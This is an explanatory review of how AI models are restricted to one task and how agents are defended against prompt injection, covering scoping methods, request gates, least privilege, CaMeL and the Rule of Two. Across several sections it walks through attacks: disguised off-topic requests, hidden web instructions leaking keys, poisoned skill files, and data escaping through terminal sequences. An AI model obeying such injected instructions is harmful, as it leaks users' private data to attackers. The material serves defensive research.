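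Yunis and colleagues also varied the number of refusal categories while keeping the total at 2,048 examples. Supervised fine-tuning improved a lot as variety increased. Circuit breakers had their biggest advantage when there was little variety, and sometimes got worse with more of it. The amount of data mattered less than its variety, and some methods worked with as few as 128 examples.

Scoping can also be quite precise. Yunis and colleagues trained models to accept one kind of summarisation, such as news, and refuse the rest. This worked best when the refusal examples included other kinds of summary. They recommend that most developers start with supervised fine-tuning or a probe, because small changes to the training settings can greatly change how well circuit breakers work.

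### Scoped models under attack

Yunis and colleagues then attacked the scoped versions of Mistral 7B, acting as a user who could edit the request but not the real system prompt. Some attacks added a false system prompt or a worked example of an off-topic task. Others began with an allowed exchange, implied that the model had already agreed, or encoded the request. In the attack that took the most compute, another language model kept rewriting the request in response to refusals.

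The system prompt and supervised fine-tuning both did badly, and preference training was uneven. The probe held up well but still refused legitimate requests. Circuit breakers, with or without fine-tuning first, gave the best balance, though Yunis and colleagues say none of the methods is "even close to perfect". The rewriting attack used only ten requests per category and a short search, so it is weak evidence of how the methods would hold up against a patient attacker.

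The models' activations may explain why circuit breakers did better. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training changed the activations mainly at the end of the request, while circuit breakers changed them throughout. This resembles Cao and colleagues' finding that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals just before the answer begins. If a refusal depends on a few late positions, an attacker may need to disturb only those. Yunis and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

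System prompts are the easiest method to use. In *OffTopicEval*, a larger study that tested them on newer models, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts for 21 assistants with different jobs, such as medical scheduling. Each prompt listed allowed and forbidden behaviour, gave examples of refusals and included rules for resisting injection. The off-topic requests were multiple-choice exam questions. The study also used disguised versions, which a language model rewrote to look like part of the assistant's job without changing the question's meaning.

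In some of the English results, 20 open models failed to refuse an average of 12% of the plain questions and 71% of the disguised ones.

| Model | Allowed requests accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
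| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

A developer who tested Qwen-3 235B only with plain questions would think it was almost perfectly confined to its task. Mistral 24B resisted disguised requests far better than the other models here, but it also refused more than a quarter of the requests it should have accepted.

Translating the disguised questions into Hindi raised Qwen-3 235B's refusal rate to 61.6%, while the model still accepted 97.6% of allowed requests. Using a less common language often makes jailbreaks more successful, but here translation may have spoiled the disguise. Lei and colleagues also added reminders to the prompt, which improved refusals by up to 41% for Llama 3.3 70B. The disguises were ready-made, so an adaptive attack could probably do better.

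### A separate gate

A developer can have each request checked before it reaches the model, rather than relying on the model to refuse. A general model can do this checking well. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) tested classifiers that sort customer requests into known types and should flag any that fit none of them. Claude caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, while a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a small language model, caught 58.1%. But the reported scores imply that RoBERTa's flags were correct more often, about 98% of the time compared with about 84% for Claude's.

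*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. A small classifier handles the requests it is confident about, and a fine-tuned language model decides the rest. The design has the same weakness as the two-stage filter in *Scam Shield*, because the larger model never checks what the small classifier confidently accepts.

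A gate can also be trained without refusal examples. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, trained one only on allowed text. It records which internal features tend to follow one another from layer to layer in Google's Gemma 2, and flags requests that produce unusual sequences. Requests close to the allowed topic were much harder to detect than distant ones. On a dataset of 150 narrowly defined request types, performance fell sharply on the smaller Gemma model. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features were too coarse to separate such similar requests.

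### Refusing a request and being unable to do it

If a general model restricted to summarising refuses to write a poem, an attacker who gets past the refusal may still get one. A model that is unable to do other tasks gives stronger protection than one that refuses them. The fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier scored 96.8% on one application's request types and exactly 0% on another's, because it could not output the second application's labels.

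Tests that check only whether a model refuses can easily mistake an inability to answer for a successful attack. In Yunis and colleagues' tests, encoding requests in Base64 seemed to defeat every scoping method because the models didn't refuse. But the replies tended to be useless to an attacker, either generic, such as an encoded "Hello world!", or not valid Base64.

The UK and US AI institutes tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found a similar gap between what it would attempt and what it could do. According to NIST, the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the tests. On a simulated company network, however, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

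It is less clear which kind of protection circuit breakers provide. Zou and colleagues describe them as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output. In their tests, the average attack success rate against Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of ordinary performance. But Schwinn and Geisler (2024) strengthened one of the white-box attacks in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, and it succeeded every time against both models Zou and colleagues had released. White-box attacks matter mainly for open models, but this one shows that the ability was still in the weights.

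### Removing a capability

Unlearning tries to remove an ability after training. RMU, the method from which Zou and colleagues developed circuit breakers, picks a random direction $u$ and trains the model on hazardous text to minimise

$$\lVert h(x)-c\,u\rVert,$$

where $c$ is a large constant. All hazardous text then produces roughly the same meaningless activations, whatever it says. Zou and colleagues found that $c$ needed a lot of tuning. Like circuit breakers, RMU redirects activations, and an attacker may be able to direct them back. A developer therefore can't treat poor answers to ordinary questions as proof that the knowledge is gone.

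Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning the ability at all. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse of the open model, which it released in October 2026. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3.

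The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. The cuts presumably applied only to this later training, so they couldn't remove abilities Kimi K3 already had. Better general coding probably also improved the model's hacking, since finding a flaw in a program requires understanding the program.

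An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, likewise argues that a model trained to reason like a chemist will also understand explosives. Filtering should work best on abilities that depend on specific facts found in few other places, and worst on those that follow from general skill. This limits its use for confining a model to one task. A review summariser does not need to write poems or answer exam questions, but it needs a broad command of language to understand customer reviews of thousands of products, and much the same command of language lets it do those other tasks.

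### A false summary from a perfectly scoped model

Suppose a shop has a summariser that only ever summarises reviews. Nineteen customers write that a kettle leaks. The seller then posts a twentieth review, falsely claiming that the leak affected only an older version. The summariser writes: "Early buyers reported leaks, which the manufacturer has since fixed."

None of the five methods would prevent this. The shop asked for a summary and the model produced one, so there was nothing to refuse. Training the model to resist prompt injection wouldn't help, because the seller's review, like Chen and colleagues' false bug report, contains no instruction. Removing the model's knowledge of hacking, poetry or chemistry wouldn't help either.

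Yunis and colleagues' study doesn't cover this case, because its attacks test only whether a model answers off-topic requests. To prevent the false summary, the shop would have to check whether the claim is true, for example by giving more weight to verified buyers or by asking the manufacturer. Limiting the model's tools and data wouldn't be enough, because the seller's attack relies only on the access the summariser needs to read reviews and publish a summary.

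## Does limiting what the system may do protect more than specialising the model?

Limits on tools and data can still stop an attacker who controls the review summariser from issuing refunds or leaking customers' addresses. Task fine-tuning, refusals and injection training are all meant to make attacks succeed less often. Limits on tools and data reduce what a successful attack can do, and they still work when the attacker has completely fooled the model.

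### Least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the permissions the job needs. The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error, according to a page of the paper reproduced in Levchenko's course slides, *Principles* (2017). Two related principles are to deny access unless a rule permits it and to check every access.

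*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. Summarising one project's open issues requires two read-only tools. A common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and covers every project the user can access. In one reported attack, an instruction planted in a public project led an agent to copy material from the user's private projects and publish it. A token that could only read the public project would have prevented this, whatever the model did.

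For an agent, the principle covers more than which tools it may use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also applies it to whether the current step needs a tool, details such as the recipient or amount, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority an agent passes to a helper.

### What tools and add-on files expose

*Silent Egress* measured how easily an agent with web access leaks data. The user asked it to summarise a page, and the software automatically loaded the page's title, description and text. The attacker had hidden an instruction there to send a secret key to the attacker's server. The agent sent data in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95% of the successful attacks its reply to the user looked harmless. It never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs with clean pages.

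The study then tested several defences, with 30 runs each. A warning in the system prompt cut the leak rate from 100% to 67%, and marking the web content as untrusted made no difference. An allowlist of web domains cut the leak rate to zero, even though the model tried to send the data in every run. The set-up favoured the attacker, because it used one small model and put the key directly in the model's context. However, the test was easy for the allowlist, because the attacker's domain was not on it, and a real attacker might route the data through a permitted site.

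Attackers can also reach an agent through add-on files. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a user installs to help an agent with a job such as making presentations. In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) planted harmful instructions in 23 skills and paired them with tasks to make 202 test cases. In one skill, a "design principle" told the agent to upload every edited presentation to an outside server as a backup.

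When the planted instruction was plainly harmful, attack success rates ranged from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. When it could have been legitimate, like the backup instruction, the rates ranged from 41% to 79%. The second range is harder to interpret, because an agent with no other information can't know whether the company owns the server. Training a model to ignore instructions in data doesn't help much here, since a skill file consists of instructions.

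Attacks succeeded more often when the harmful code was in a separate script, partly because agents ran scripts without reading them. A specialised model that ran the same script would upload the same files. Schmotz and colleagues recommend giving each skill only the privileges it needs, though they didn't test this. For example, a presentation skill with no network access couldn't upload anything.

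### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some agents need both private data and the ability to act, so a shorter list of tools isn't enough. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to prevent untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. In one example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe.

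In the simplest of these designs, the model fixes its plan first. Before opening the calendar, for example, it commits to two steps, reading today's entries and emailing John Doe. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third step, but it can change the contents of the email.

Software has to enforce the agent's plan. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average against agents that wrote a plan but used it only as guidance, compared with 91% against agents that decided step by step.

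A stricter design uses two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never processes untrusted text. When it needs something from that text, it sends a request to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software stores the answer under a label such as `$VAR$`. The privileged model can instruct the software to email `$VAR$` to John Doe without receiving its contents, so an injection in the calendar never reaches the model that chooses the actions.

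CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a record of where data came from. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short Python program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which sources each value depends on, and checks the values against the developer's policies before each tool call. A policy might forbid emailing anything derived from private files to anyone not allowed to read them. The software around the model thus supplies some of the provenance that language models lack.

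The policies matter as much as the separation. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), reruns of CaMeL without policy checks let injections through, including 138 of 141 in one category of tests with the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became far less useful. In one task, the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file asked for, which gave the attacker control again when there were no policies.

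A system that tracks data can also miss indirect leaks. Suppose a program sends one of two harmless messages depending on whether some private notes mention a merger. Neither message contains any of the notes, but the recipient learns whether they mention a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example of such a leak, in which the system tracks data but not the choices that depend on it.

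Protection can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants over Slack, a messaging service. The summary contained an injection from the applicant database. The coordinator did not act on the injection, but it pasted the summary into its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Across their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and never when the agents also passed untrusted data through a separate channel.

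### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts a combination of permissions. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so the developer can stop it by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by keeping private mail out of its reach, or by letting it write only to trusted recipients.

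Withdrawing a permission halfway through a session may not protect private data that the model has already read, because that data stays in its context. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore count every property the agent has had since the session began.

The rule is easy to apply but coarse. Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't cover lesser harms, such as false information in the agent's answer. The rule also depends on the developer recognising every channel to the outside. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a spreadsheet cell made a model print a special sequence of characters. The Mac's Terminal program turned the sequence into a network request containing customer data, so the data left without the model calling a tool.

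### Security and lost usefulness

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) used AgentDojo, whose tasks involve email, banking, travel and workplace chat, to compare several of these defences against a ready-made attack. They averaged results over 15 open models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
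| None | 59.4% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 3.12% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 1.54% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's own model writes the rules or plan that software then enforces. If the model writes a rule that is too loose, the software enforces it as written. Attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% with the largest. Larger models were more vulnerable to injection, and the rules they wrote didn't make up for it.

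CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, uses ordinary code rather than the model to decide what is permitted. Before the model reads untrusted text, it commits to every action that would change anything. The code then blocks any recipient, amount or web address that the user didn't state. This design largely explains why no attacks succeeded, but that result covers only actions. Xu and colleagues left out 20 test cases in which the attacker wanted a particular sentence in the final answer, which CapLite doesn't prevent.

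CaMeL's usefulness is low partly because the small models often wrote programs that wouldn't run, which happened in 68% of runs with one model. An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it does very little. DRIFT stopped every attack on four models, but each of those models completed less than 10% of its tasks under attack.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on commercial models against an attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds. On GPT-4o mini, this adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence, 28.0% with PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every ready-made attack, 7.7% with Progent and 6.4% with DRIFT. Stronger models lose less usefulness in some tests. In this one, Progent reduced usefulness by at most seven points on any model, whereas DRIFT reduced it by 18 points on GPT-4o mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL was the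 most effective defence overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Six rounds is a short search, so an attacker who used more rounds might do better against the defences that rely on a model's judgement.

CaMeL is also slow. In *AttriGuard* (2026), tasks on a Gemini model took 165 seconds on average with CaMeL and 11 seconds without a defence.

### One message, two email assistants

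Suppose a user asks an assistant every morning to summarise the overnight mail and send the summary to a colleague, Dana. One version of the assistant uses a small model fine-tuned only for this job. The model outputs a summary, a list of attachments and a list of recipients. The software around it attaches any mailbox file the model lists and sends the email to any address the model lists.

The other version uses an ordinary chat model with no special training against injection. The software around the model gives it only the overnight mail, allows no attachments or links, and takes the recipient from the user's request.

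In an email, an attacker poses as the payroll department and asks for today's summary to include last year's salary letters and to go to an outside auditor as well.

| Step | Specialised model, wide permissions | General model, narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the message | It may treat the request as part of its job | It may treat the request as part of its job |
| Model obeys | It lists the salary letters and the auditor's address | It asks for the same letters and address |
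| Software responds | It attaches the letters and sends the email | It has no way to attach them and ignores the address |
| Result | The attacker receives the salary letters | Dana receives a summary that may include a false payroll notice |

Specialising the model gives little protection because the attacker asks for attachments and recipients, which the model routinely produces. Specialisation might well have blocked an instruction to write and run a program.

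The specialised model may still obey such messages less often than the general one. Suppose, for illustration, that it obeys 5% of them and each time leaks the letters, which does 100 points of harm. The general model obeys 50%, but can only produce a misleading summary, which does 2 points. The expected harm per message is then 5 points for the specialised model and 1 for the general one. The specialised model would have to obey fewer than 1% of the messages to do less harm.

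The result depends on what the attacker wants. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker could use an injected email to ask a coworker to approve a sensitive action, and the false payroll notice could be used on Dana in the same way. If that is the attacker's aim, the narrow permissions prevent nothing, and a model that obeys injected instructions less often is safer. A developer can also combine a specialised model with narrow permissions, which should be the safest choice for a job this predictable. No published experiment seems to test all four combinations on the same messages.

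### Do narrow permissions defeat the purpose of a general agent?

The usual objection is that people choose a general agent because they can't list in advance what it will need to do. Parkinson and colleagues' coding assistant might summarise the issues in one project, then have to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and then work on another project. A user might also tell an agent to do everything on a to-do list, and the plan then depends on text the agent hasn't read yet. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most defences can't support tasks like this.

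Asking the user to approve each extra permission gives only partial protection. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably legitimate, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but a user who approves nearly every request may not notice a harmful one.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that their designs prevent agents from doing arbitrary tasks. They chose this restriction because they think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees. They argue that many useful jobs don't need that freedom. An email assistant has to understand almost any message, but untrusted messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. The developer can therefore keep a general model that understands varied messages and restrict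 what it is allowed to do.

Another approach is to let permissions change with the task. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with very few permissions and gain more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each temporary permission would use up part of a budget, and more powerful ones would use more. The agent would see these amounts when choosing what to do, while separate software enforced the limits. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the idea, and an agent under an attacker's control could still misuse any permissions it had gained.

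Strict designs may also limit usefulness less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their multi-agent version of CaMeL tended to reduce usefulness less with more capable models, and only modestly with the strongest.

The objection is strongest for agents that must take instructions from what they read. Their developers have to rely more on the model's own resistance to injection and on human approval. The objection is much weaker when the system has one known job, because the developer can list the necessary permissions before choosing a model.
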